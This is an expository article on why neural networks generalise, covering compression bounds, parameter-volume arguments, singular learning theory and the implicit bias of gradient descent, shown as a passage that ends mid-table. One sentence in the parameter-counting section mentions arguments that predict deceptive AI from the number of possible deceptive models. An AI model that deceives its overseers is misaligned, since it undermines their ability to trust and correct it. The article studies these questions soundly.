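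Suppose the next word is "yes" or "no", and the teacher gives each a probability of 1/2, while the student gives "yes" 1/4 and "no" 3/4. Encoding a word drawn from the teacher using the student's probabilities takes 1.21 bits on average. One bit is the entropy of the teacher's distribution. The divergence is the other 0.21 bits, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, even if the words remain unpredictable.

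For transformers with 100 million parameters, trained on text or images, this code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. At 20 tokens per parameter, Qiu and colleagues report a code of close to 1 bit per parameter for language models, well below the 3.5 to 4 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found networks could store when trained on random data. Going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 would reduce the main term in the formula of Finzi and colleagues from 1.5 nats to under 0.4.

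The code length also grew more slowly than the parameter count. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size, apart from the smallest models. In experiments on web text with models of up to a billion parameters, larger models needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss. Larger ensembles, which averaged the predictions of up to eight models, also needed fewer bits. A code based on rounded weights would need about eight times as many bits for an ensemble of eight as for a single model.

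The resulting bounds are token-level, like those of Finzi and colleagues, and they tighten as models grow. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 2 billion characters of OpenWebText, treating each character as a token. As the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, the bound on their loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character, compared with a loss of 4.56 for random guessing. With larger models and proportionally more data, the bounds were also tighter than those from an idealised method that stores every weight in 4 bits with no loss of quality.

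The length of the same code can reveal overfitting. As a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its code length grew faster than the loss fell. The bound was best after about one pass through the data.

The certificate applies to the student. For someone who wants to compress an existing model, the student is an approximation whose loss is higher by roughly the remaining divergence per token between the two. Nobody has sent a model this way. The sender would have to generate about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ candidates for each batch, which is impossible for large batches, so Qiu and colleagues sampled directly from the teacher and added up the divergences. The bound requires only that a code of this length exists.

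They also expect shorter codes to be possible. The message includes everything the student learned, even what it later forgot, so it can only get longer during training. If the number of bits per parameter keeps falling at the same rate, the certified gap will shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow, but this is an extrapolation from models of at most a billion parameters.

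## The view that the share of parameter settings decides

The code-length bounds work with any prior fixed in advance. Drawing all of a network's parameters at random gives one such prior, in which each function's probability is its *share* of the parameter settings. On the parameter-share view, networks generalise because the functions that do well on real data have large shares, and because training tends to find functions with large shares.

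### Counting settings instead of functions

The three-input unit is small enough to work out every share. A setting computes "always 0" if the bias $b$ plus all the positive weights is at most 0. With $b=-1$, at most one weight can be positive, which leaves 20 settings. With $b=0$, no weight can be positive, which leaves 8, and with $b=1$, no setting qualifies. So 28 of the 81 settings compute "always 0". A setting computes "always 1" only if $b=1$ and no weight is negative, which leaves 8 settings. Each of the remaining 45 settings computes a function that no other setting computes.

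"Always 0" therefore has a probability of 1/47, or about 2%, if we count functions, but 28/81, or about 35%, if we count settings. The probability of majority falls from 1/47 to 1/81 when we count settings instead of functions. The same choice of what to count matters in arguments that predict deceptive AI from the number of possible deceptive models.

The difference also affects learning. If the sample gives both 000 and 100 the label 0, eighteen functions fit, and a learner that picks one of them at random returns "always 0" about 6% of the time. But 45 settings fit, and 28 of them compute "always 0", so a learner that picks a fitting setting at random returns it about 62% of the time. With the earlier sample of 000, 110 and 111, both learners have the same chance of returning each function, because each of the nine functions that fit has exactly one setting.

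### Random networks favour simple functions

A unit with 81 settings is weak evidence about large networks. In 2018 Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are $2^{128}$ Boolean functions of seven variables, about $3\times10^{38}$, and the network can compute almost all of them. They sampled as many as $10^{10}$ random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

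Some functions appeared many times, whereas a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions had equal shares. The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to $1/(88.7\,r)$, so the most common one had a share of about 1%. If this pattern holds for the functions too rare to appear in the sample, the shares span 39 orders of magnitude. The choice of distribution for the random parameters made little difference.

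Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string in a fixed order and computing the string's *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, which depends on how many distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds in it. All the functions with large shares had low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest Boolean formula for the function, gave similar results.

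Part of this follows from a general argument. Anyone who knows the parameter–function map can calculate the share $P(f)$ of every function and then give each function a code word of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. A function with a large share therefore has a short description, provided that the map itself is simple to describe. Turned round, this gives an upper limit on the share,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

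where $K(f)$ is the measured complexity and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map. The limit rules out complex functions with large shares, but a simple function may still have a tiny share. The argument also doesn't prove that the shares are unequal in the first place, which is why the experiments were needed.

Parity is a simple function, but only a tiny share of parameter settings produce it. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that for very wide random ReLU networks with $n$ binary inputs, the nearest bit string with a different label is on average at least about $\sqrt{n/(2\pi\ln n)}$ bit flips away. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is nearly five flips. If random bits are flipped one after another, the number of flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to $n$, and in simulations it is about $n/3$. For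 a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions, the corresponding numbers are one and two.

Flipping any single input bit changes the parity, so the share of parameter settings that compute parity is exponentially small in $n$, even though a very short program computes it. In this proof, random networks are biased towards functions that are insensitive to small changes in the input. All such functions have short descriptions, but so do many sensitive ones.

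### What happens when the bias is weaker

In the early experiments, researchers could not change the networks' bias towards simple functions much, so it remained unclear whether some other property made the networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary this bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They replaced the ReLU units with tanh units and drew the weights from a normal distribution of adjustable width $\sigma_w$. Increasing $\sigma_w$ pushes such a network into a chaotic regime, where the preference for simple functions is weaker.

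They drew $10^8$ settings of a network with seven inputs and ten layers at each width from 1 to 8. At $\sigma_w=1$, a function's share of the settings fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so a random setting was about equally likely to give a function at each level of complexity.

At $\sigma_w=8$ the simplest functions still had shares about $10^{25}$ times the average, but random settings of the network nearly always gave complex functions. This can happen because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. If each function's share falls as $2^{-0.8K}$ instead of $2^{-K}$, and there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, their total share grows as $2^{0.2K}$. Functions with 120 bits of complexity are then together about a million times as likely as those with 20.

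Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, using a variant of gradient descent, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias made far more errors and usually learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both networks did badly. A learner that chose uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

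In a further test they discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. For the uniform learner, the error grew in proportion to the limit once the limit passed the target's complexity, as the finite-class bound predicts. For the $\sigma_w=1$ network, raising the limit hardly changed the error, because the extra functions it allowed had too small a share of the parameter settings for the network to learn them.

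The shares also predicted what training would find. A function with true error $\epsilon$ fits $m$ independent examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so its chance of being the result should be roughly proportional to

$$P(f)\,(1-\epsilon)^m.$$

A function that is wrong on a quarter of the inputs fits all 64 examples in about one of every 100 million random samples. For training to find it as often as the target, its share of parameter settings must be about 100 million times the target's, which at $\sigma_w=1$ means it must be about 27 bits simpler. Mingard and colleagues used an approximation of this formula that groups functions by complexity, and it matched the main features of actual training results for several targets and sample sizes.

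This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the bias and the errors changed with it. It isn't conclusive, because $\sigma_w$ also sets the starting point of gradient descent and could affect training in other ways. On the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10, errors also rose with $\sigma_w$ and with depth, but those networks are too big to calculate the full prediction. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They allow that the training method may explain why some generalise better than others.

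### A large share acts like a small class

The true function's share of parameter settings also leads to a guarantee. Suppose this share is $p$, and guess-and-check draws random settings until one fits the training data. The true function fits any sample, so the procedure stops no later than when it draws that function, which takes $1/p$ guesses on average. Because the guesses don't depend on the data, they could all be drawn before seeing it. The procedure therefore returns a function from a list of about $1/p$ functions fixed in advance, and the finite-class bound applies with $1/p$ in place of $|H|$.

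The exact length of the list depends on the sample, which breaks the condition that the class be fixed beforehand. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, dealt with this by using a generous upper limit on the length, which costs little because only its logarithm matters. For $p<1/2$ and $\delta<1/5$, they proved that the returned function has true error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of examples is larger than

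$$\frac{\ln(1/p) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the three-input unit, $1/p$ is about 2.9 if the true function is "always 0" and 81 if it is majority. The class has only 47 functions, so someone who expects majority would do better to weight them all equally.

The gain can be very large in a large network. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 16-bit parameters has about a million parameters. If a network with only 10 hidden units computes the true function, the large network computes it too whenever 10 of its units have the right weights and the outgoing weights of the other 990 are zero. The incoming weights of those 990 units, about 990,000 numbers, can take any values, so only 11,011 parameters need particular values. Therefore $\ln(1/p)$ is at most about 122,000, compared with 11.1 million for the logarithm of the number of settings. At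 $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, about 2.4 million examples are enough, instead of 222 million.

Buzaglo and colleagues also proved that, for most samples, the fraction of fitting parameter settings that have high true error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. These results assume that a small network computes the true function.

A related PAC-Bayes bound uses the combined share $P(U)$ of all the functions that fit the sample. The true function is one of them, so $P(U)$ is at least $p$. If the learner picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their shares, its average true error $\epsilon$ satisfies

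$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(U)$ with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width. With 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, the bound for a convolutional network was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. By the formula, a random parameter setting then fits all 10,000 labels with a probability of roughly $10^{-620}$, far higher than the $10^{-3010}$ expected if all labellings were equally likely. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5% and the error was 32.0%. When the team replaced some labels with random ones, $P(U)$ fell, and both the bound and the error rose.

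Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) ran a larger test in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, comparing 19 architectures on five image datasets. Their version of the bound tracked how the error changed with the dataset, the sample size and the architecture. It did not capture the effect of a network's width. As expected, it also did not capture the effect of the choice of training algorithm, because the formula does not include the algorithm.

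These guarantees depend on the true function having a large share of the parameter settings, which the architecture alone cannot ensure. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a function generalises well depends on the data it will meet later, so the network alone cannot determine whether good functions take up most of the space. They regard the dominance of good functions as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, on problems where the truth is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues identify the same missing step in such explanations, a reason why a simplicity bias is a *good* bias. Wilson answers that real-world data tends to be simple too, but this is a claim about the world that counting parameter settings cannot prove.

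### How the volume shrinks near a best fit

With real-valued parameters, the settings that compute one exact function often have zero volume, just as a point or a curve in a plane has zero area. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed from the late 1990s, instead measures how fast the volume of settings within a given margin of the best one shrinks as that margin narrows.

Take two models with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1. In the first, the loss exceeds its minimum by $a^2+b^2$. The settings with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$. In the second, the excess loss is $a^2b^2$. This happens when a model predicts $abx$ from an input $x$ and the right prediction is always 0. If either parameter is zero, the other can take any value. The good settings form a cross along the two axes, with area

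$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\ln(1/\varepsilon).$$

| Excess loss below | Area for $a^2+b^2$ | Area for $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Each time the limit becomes 100 times stricter, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 and the cross only by a factor of 6 or 7.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, state the general law. Near a best setting, the volume for small $\varepsilon$ behaves like

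$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*, and the whole number $m$ (not the sample size here) is its multiplicity. The disc has $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$, and the cross has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. When $m=1$, specifying the good settings requires $\lambda$ more bits each time the permitted excess loss halves. Higher powers make the landscape even flatter, so an excess loss of $a^2b^4$ has $\lambda=1/4$.

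If the loss curves upwards in all $d$ directions, as in an ordinary regression, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, half the number of parameters. In a neural network, the parameters can move in many directions without changing the function, which lowers $\lambda$.

The exponent matters because of a quantity that Bayesian statisticians use to compare models, the *free energy*. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the data, averaged over all parameter settings according to the prior, so it plays the same part as $\ln(1/P(U))$ in the last bound. With $n$ examples, a setting whose excess loss is $\varepsilon$ gives the data a probability smaller by a factor of about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. Only settings with $\varepsilon$ below roughly $1/n$ contribute much, and their volume is $V(1/n)$, or about $n^{-\lambda}(\ln n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the formula that Watanabe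 (2012) states in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*:

$$F \approx nL_n + \lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n,$$

where $L_n$ is the best setting's average loss on the data. The standard criterion for ordinary models has $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$ in place of the last two terms. For 1,000 examples, these terms come to 6.9 for the disc and 1.5 for the cross, though both models have two parameters.

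The formula describes a tradeoff between fit and volume. Suppose one region of parameter space has an average loss 0.01 higher than another, but its $\lambda$ is lower by 10. Ignoring the smaller terms, the region with the lower $\lambda$ has more of the probability up to about 9,100 examples, and the region with the lower loss has more after that.

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate it by taking small noisy steps around a trained setting and measuring how much the loss rises on average. They checked the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the correct value. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated $\lambda$ fell and test accuracy rose. The training procedure therefore seems to influence which region of parameter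 space a network ends up in, which would not be expected if the share of parameter settings alone decided the outcome.

### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who worked on the early experiments with random networks, thinks singular learning theory doesn't explain generalisation. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse argues that what a network learns from limited data depends on its prior over settings and its parameter–function map, which the theory's general theorems barely address. The theorems show that settings with low $\lambda$ come to dominate, but a setting with low $\lambda$ need not compute a simple function.

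The two can differ even in a model with one parameter. Suppose the model predicts $cx$ from $x$, with slope $c = a^3 + 0.73$, where $a$ is the parameter. As $a$ varies, $c$ takes every real value, so the class is the same as if $c$ itself were the parameter. If the true slope is 0.73, the excess loss is proportional to $a^6$, which gives $\lambda=1/6$. For any other true slope, including 0, $\lambda$ is 1/2. The model therefore favours the slope 0.73 only because of how the slope is written in terms of $a$.

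Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any change of parameters that is smooth in both directions, and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) records a similar result. By contrast, merely rescaling the parameters can change common measures of flatness. But the invariance result does not cover the step from $c$ to $a$, which is not smooth in both directions because the cube root has infinite slope at zero.

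Skalse's own example, meant to favour $x^4$ over simpler functions, was a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 parameters, some of them multiplied together. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, a co-author of Lau's paper, was not sure which function had the lower $\lambda$ in that case, but agreed that such models exist. Murfet replied that $\lambda$ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure a function's complexity in the abstract.

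Murfet also separated two questions. One is how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalise at all, and Murfet thinks that singular learning theory comes close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Here Murfet conceded that the theory has no deep answer yet, and Skalse said that this was exactly the criticism. What the theory adds, in Murfet's view, is a reduction. For a setting drawn from the Bayesian posterior, the expected loss on new data is about

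$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda+\nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is the best achievable loss and $\nu$ is a second coefficient, the singular fluctuation. The problem is then to explain why these three numbers are small for neural networks on natural data.

Another commenter called the polynomial example pathological and expected low $\lambda$ to go with simplicity in practice. Skalse agreed that this is almost certainly true of neural networks, but regards it as an extra assumption that makes the rest of the theory unnecessary for explaining generalisation. It would be enough that simple functions have large shares and that training samples functions roughly in proportion to those shares.

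The criticism seems right about what the theorems prove, but it does not make $\lambda$ useless as a measurement. Skalse expects the theory to help with sudden changes during training.

Skalse's other main complaint is that the theory describes the limit of unlimited data, where classical theory already guarantees good performance. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) makes progress on this point by deriving bounds that contain $\lambda$ and hold for finite samples. The bounds still do not show which functions have a low $\lambda$.

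### Measuring the volume around a trained network

One can also try to measure the volume at a fixed tolerance, instead of the rate at which it shrinks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained parameter setting and move in a random direction until the network's outputs differ from the original by more than a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. They repeat this in many directions to map out a region of nearly identical behaviour. The region's *local volume* is the probability that a draw from the network's initialisation distribution lands inside it.

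The volume is hard to estimate because it depends on the distance raised to the power of the number of parameters. With 31 million parameters, a direction that reaches 1% further contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much. Nearly all the volume comes from a few rare directions that reach far, and a random sample will miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for this afterwards, using information that the Adam training algorithm already collects. Overestimates are very unlikely, so they treat larger estimates as more accurate.

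For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose put the probability at about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, with a tolerance of 0.01 nats. As a code length, this is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. Storing each weight directly takes only 16 bits, so the figure is not a useful measure of how far the network can be compressed. The true volume may be much larger than the estimate, or the initial distribution may be a poor prior for trained weights. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

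Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than single values. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a "poisoned" version, whose training loss included an extra term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted the training data but did worse on new images, and ended with a smaller local volume. The difference was visible even on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order switched after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

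These results fit the parameter-share view, but they concern only one kind of deliberately damaged network. They also don't fit well with singular learning theory. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance, the volume grew with an exponent of about half the number of parameters, as if the landscape had no flat directions. Estimates of $\lambda$ are well below that. They suspect that the mismatch arises because they measured changes in behaviour instead of loss, or because the initial distribution limits how much very long flat directions can add to the volume.

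Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training picks settings exactly in proportion to their volume. Gradient descent moves fastest in steep directions, so it does not spread out evenly within a region. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's total volume.

Even a perfect measurement of local volume would not test that claim directly, because local volume measures how many settings behave like the trained network, while the result of training depends on where it starts. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) defines the quantity that matters for training as the probability that an optimiser, started from a random setting, ends at a given function. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would show how closely the two probabilities agree.

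## The view that the training procedure decides

On the training-procedure view, gradient descent has an *implicit bias* towards functions that generalise well, so it returns them more often than guess-and-check does. If the two methods returned each function about equally often, the training procedure would hardly matter. The bias is implicit because it comes from how the algorithm moves through parameter space rather than from an explicit penalty.

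### The smallest weights that fit

In the simplest example, a linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained on a single input, (1, 1), with label 2. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit this example perfectly, including (2, 0), (0, 2) and (100, −98), but for the new input (1, 0) these three predict 2, 0 and 100 respectively.

Gradient descent on the squared error $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$ settles on one particular fit. The derivative is $2(w_1+w_2-2)$ for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), then (0.784, 0.784), and approach (1, 1), the exact fit with the smallest *norm*, the length $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$.

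In any linear model with squared error that can fit its data exactly, gradient descent starting from zero weights converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the data, provided the steps are small enough. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the final weights are also such a combination. Any other exact fit differs from the final weights by a vector at right angles to every training input, and therefore to the final weights themselves, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is longer.

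With the same class and the same data, the result depends on the training procedure. When gradient descent starts at (3, 0), the difference between the weights stays at 3, and it ends at (2.5, −0.5). If the model stores the first weight as $w_1 = 10v$ and gradient descent adjusts $v$, then $w_1$ moves 100 times as fast as $w_2$, and gradient descent starting at zero ends at about (1.98, 0.02). A method that fits one weight at a time stops at (2, 0). Guess-and-check, with both weights drawn evenly between −3 and 3 and a small error allowed, returns values of $w_1$ spread evenly between −1 and 3.

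The mathematics does not make (1, 1) the right answer. If the true weights are (2, 0), gradient descent from zero is off by 1 on the input (1, 0), and the method that fits one weight at a time is correct. Like the simplicity bias of random networks, a bias towards small norms helps only on data that suit it.

### The widest margin

Classification has a similar result, but the measure is the *margin*, the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose (1, 0) has label 1, (0, −2) has label 0, and a linear classifier outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$. Any two positive weights classify both examples correctly.

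The usual training loss is close to $e^{-w_1} + e^{-2w_2}$ once both examples are well classified. It never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. For this simplified loss and very small steps, the weights after training time $t$ are

$$w_1 = \ln(1+t), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac12\ln(1+4t).$$

Their ratio is 1.67 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 1.82 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, and it tends to 2. At a ratio of 2, both examples lie 0.89 from the boundary, and no other direction gives a wider margin. The ratio tends to 2 because an example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as the classifier's confidence on it grows, so the examples with the lowest confidence eventually determine the direction.

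Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent for linear classifiers converges to the maximum-margin direction on any linearly separable data, as Peleg and Hein (2024) recall in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. The capacity view can use this result, because linear classifiers with a wide margin on inputs of limited length have a limited fat-shattering dimension, however many weights they have. A procedure that finds wide margins therefore works as if its class were smaller.

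Deep networks are harder to analyse, and step size also matters. Near a minimum where the loss is $cw^2/2$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta c$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.5 if $c=5$ but −1.5 if $c=25$, so each step then lands further from the minimum. Gradient descent with this learning rate cannot settle in any minimum with $c$ above 20. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research that attributes the preference for flat minima to instabilities in training.

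### Bad solutions close to good ones

An implicit bias can explain generalisation in neural networks only if there are bad solutions to avoid. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, searched for them with a poisoned loss, as Scherlis and Belrose did later:

$$(1-\beta)\times(\text{loss on the training set}) + \beta\times(\text{loss that rewards wrong answers on a second set}).$$

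The second set came from the same source as the training set, and $\beta$ controlled the balance between the two terms. A large enough network can make both nearly zero.

Huang and colleagues first used the "swiss roll" dataset, which has points of two classes arranged in a spiral. Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy. The researchers then started the poisoned search from points along the path of this training run. Close to every starting point, they found a setting with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. On photographs of house numbers, two networks with the same architecture and starting weights both reached 100% training accuracy. The normally trained network scored 97.1% on the test set, and the poisoned one scored 28.2%.

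These results rule out the idea that networks generalise because their class contains no bad fits, or because the bad fits are far from where training takes place. Something makes ordinary training avoid the bad fits, but Huang and colleagues did not attribute this mainly to gradient descent. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, two of which did not use ordinary gradient steps, and all 13 resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model that also fitted the training data perfectly.

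They credited the volume of the *basin* around each solution, meaning the nearby parameter settings with a loss below 0.1. On the house numbers, the basins of good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones. With so many parameters, basins of only slightly different widths can differ this much in volume.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, confirmed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that poisoned solutions usually have smaller basins. They then replaced the poison with additional correctly labelled data. Networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fit any 60 of those images, so their basins can be compared with those of networks trained on only those 60. The networks trained on all the images had smaller basins, even though they scored about 98% on the test set and the others scored about 68%.

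A large basin may help explain why training finds a solution, but it does not make the solution good. On these image datasets, gradient descent found solutions with large basins at every sample size. Adding data shrank the basins of poorer solutions fastest, until better solutions had the largest basins. On the swiss roll and modular arithmetic, however, training sometimes found solutions with smaller basins than those of solutions found with larger datasets.

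### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

The size of individual basins cannot settle the dispute, because many small basins may have a larger total volume than one big one. Pakman and colleagues treat the volume hypothesis as a claim about the total volume of the settings that fit the training data and generalise well. Scherlis and Belrose define it as the claim that, besides the loss, relative volumes are the main thing that determines which networks gradient descent produces. Guess-and-check directly tests Pakman and colleagues' version, because it samples the settings that fit the data in proportion to their volume.

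Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, using a version of LeNet (a small image network) with more than 10,000 parameters. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The samples had to be small because random guessing labels 32 binary examples correctly only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

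They reported that guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to that of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. This result would make the implicit bias of SGD secondary. However, they compared only networks with similar training loss. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk on the same work, they acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most networks found by guessing have a higher loss.

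Peleg and Hein found two problems with the comparison. One was that SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, which are large for this network and make its outputs large too. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is almost zero and the gradient nearly vanishes, so SGD stops making progress while the margin is still small. Guess-and-check does not have this problem, since rescaling all the weights in a layer of such a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged.

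Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guess-and-check on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With properly scaled starting weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3%, while the guess-and-check average stayed about the same.

The other problem was how to group networks by loss. Doubling the weights in one layer doubles the outputs and lowers the loss of a network that already fits, without changing any classification. A fair comparison must therefore remove the effect of scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by a product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein divided them by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, which is more closely related to the margin. At a fixed loss, wider networks found by guessing did better under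 the first method and worse under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which doesn't need this correction.

By that measure, widening the network improved SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check. Widening also hardly changed the chance that randomly chosen weights fit the training data, while SGD found much larger margins in wider networks. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and left SGD the same or worse, so Peleg and Hein attributed the effect of depth to the architecture.

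They also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, which already fitted the training data. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. This is strong evidence for the training-procedure view, because SGD moved from typical settings that fit the data to better ones without seeing any new data. But the evidence comes from tasks with two classes and at most 32 examples.

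SGD does not find the best solutions available either. The narrowest network generalised well after training on 400 examples, so its class contains parameter settings that generalise well, but SGD did not find them when training on the smaller samples.

### Estimating volumes with a random walk

Drawing random networks until one fits the data is infeasible for larger samples. If every labelling were equally likely, only one random network in $10^{600}$ would fit 600 images in ten classes. Physicists face a similar problem when they count the states of a material at each energy, and in 2001 Fugao Wang and David Landau devised an algorithm to do this.

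Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the algorithm to a small network and a spiral dataset. Most of the volume of settings with zero training error had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, combined the algorithm with a simulation method from molecular physics and studied several larger tasks. At low training loss, typical settings often matched or outperformed those found by carefully tuned SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis, although the advantage faded in wide networks.

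Pakman and colleagues wanted to explain why these results disagreed with those of Peleg and Hein. They suspected that the number of training examples caused the disagreement, so they chose sizes in between: 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Every weight in their networks was either −1 or +1, so the base network, with 75,958 weights, had $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings.

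Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. The algorithm starts by estimating $g$ as 1 everywhere and sets a factor $f$ to $e \approx 2.718$. It then walks through the settings:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and calculate the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$. Otherwise keep the old weights.
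3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current pair of accuracies by $f$.

At first the walk mostly visits pairs of accuracies that many settings share. Each visit raises the estimate for that pair, which makes later moves to it less likely. Suppose one pair has a million times as many settings as another. Random flips lead to the more common pair far more often, but once its estimate is also a million times larger, the walk accepts only one in a million of the proposed moves to it from the rarer pair. These effects cancel, so the walk visits both pairs equally often.

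When the visits are nearly even, the algorithm replaces $f$ with $\sqrt f$ to make finer corrections, and repeats this until $\ln f$ is at most $2^{-17}$. The estimates are then roughly proportional to the true counts. To save time, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies around the most common value. They divided this range among several walks that periodically exchanged settings. The longest run still took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk.

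Among settings with no training errors, the number with each test accuracy falls very quickly on either side of the most common value. Guess-and-check would therefore almost certainly return a network with a test accuracy close to that value.

### Accuracy gaps and error ratios

The table compares this value with the average test accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set. The error ratio is random sampling's error rate divided by gradient descent's.

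| Dataset and network | Random, 30 images | Gradient descent, 30 images | Error ratio | Random, 600 images | Gradient descent, 600 images | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.73 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.17 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% | 55.2% | 1.57 | 72.9% | 85.5% | 1.87 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% | 59.5% | 1.71 | 77.1% | 89.0% | 2.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.66 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.39 |
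| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% | 53.6% | 1.46 | 65.6% | 71.0% | 1.19 |
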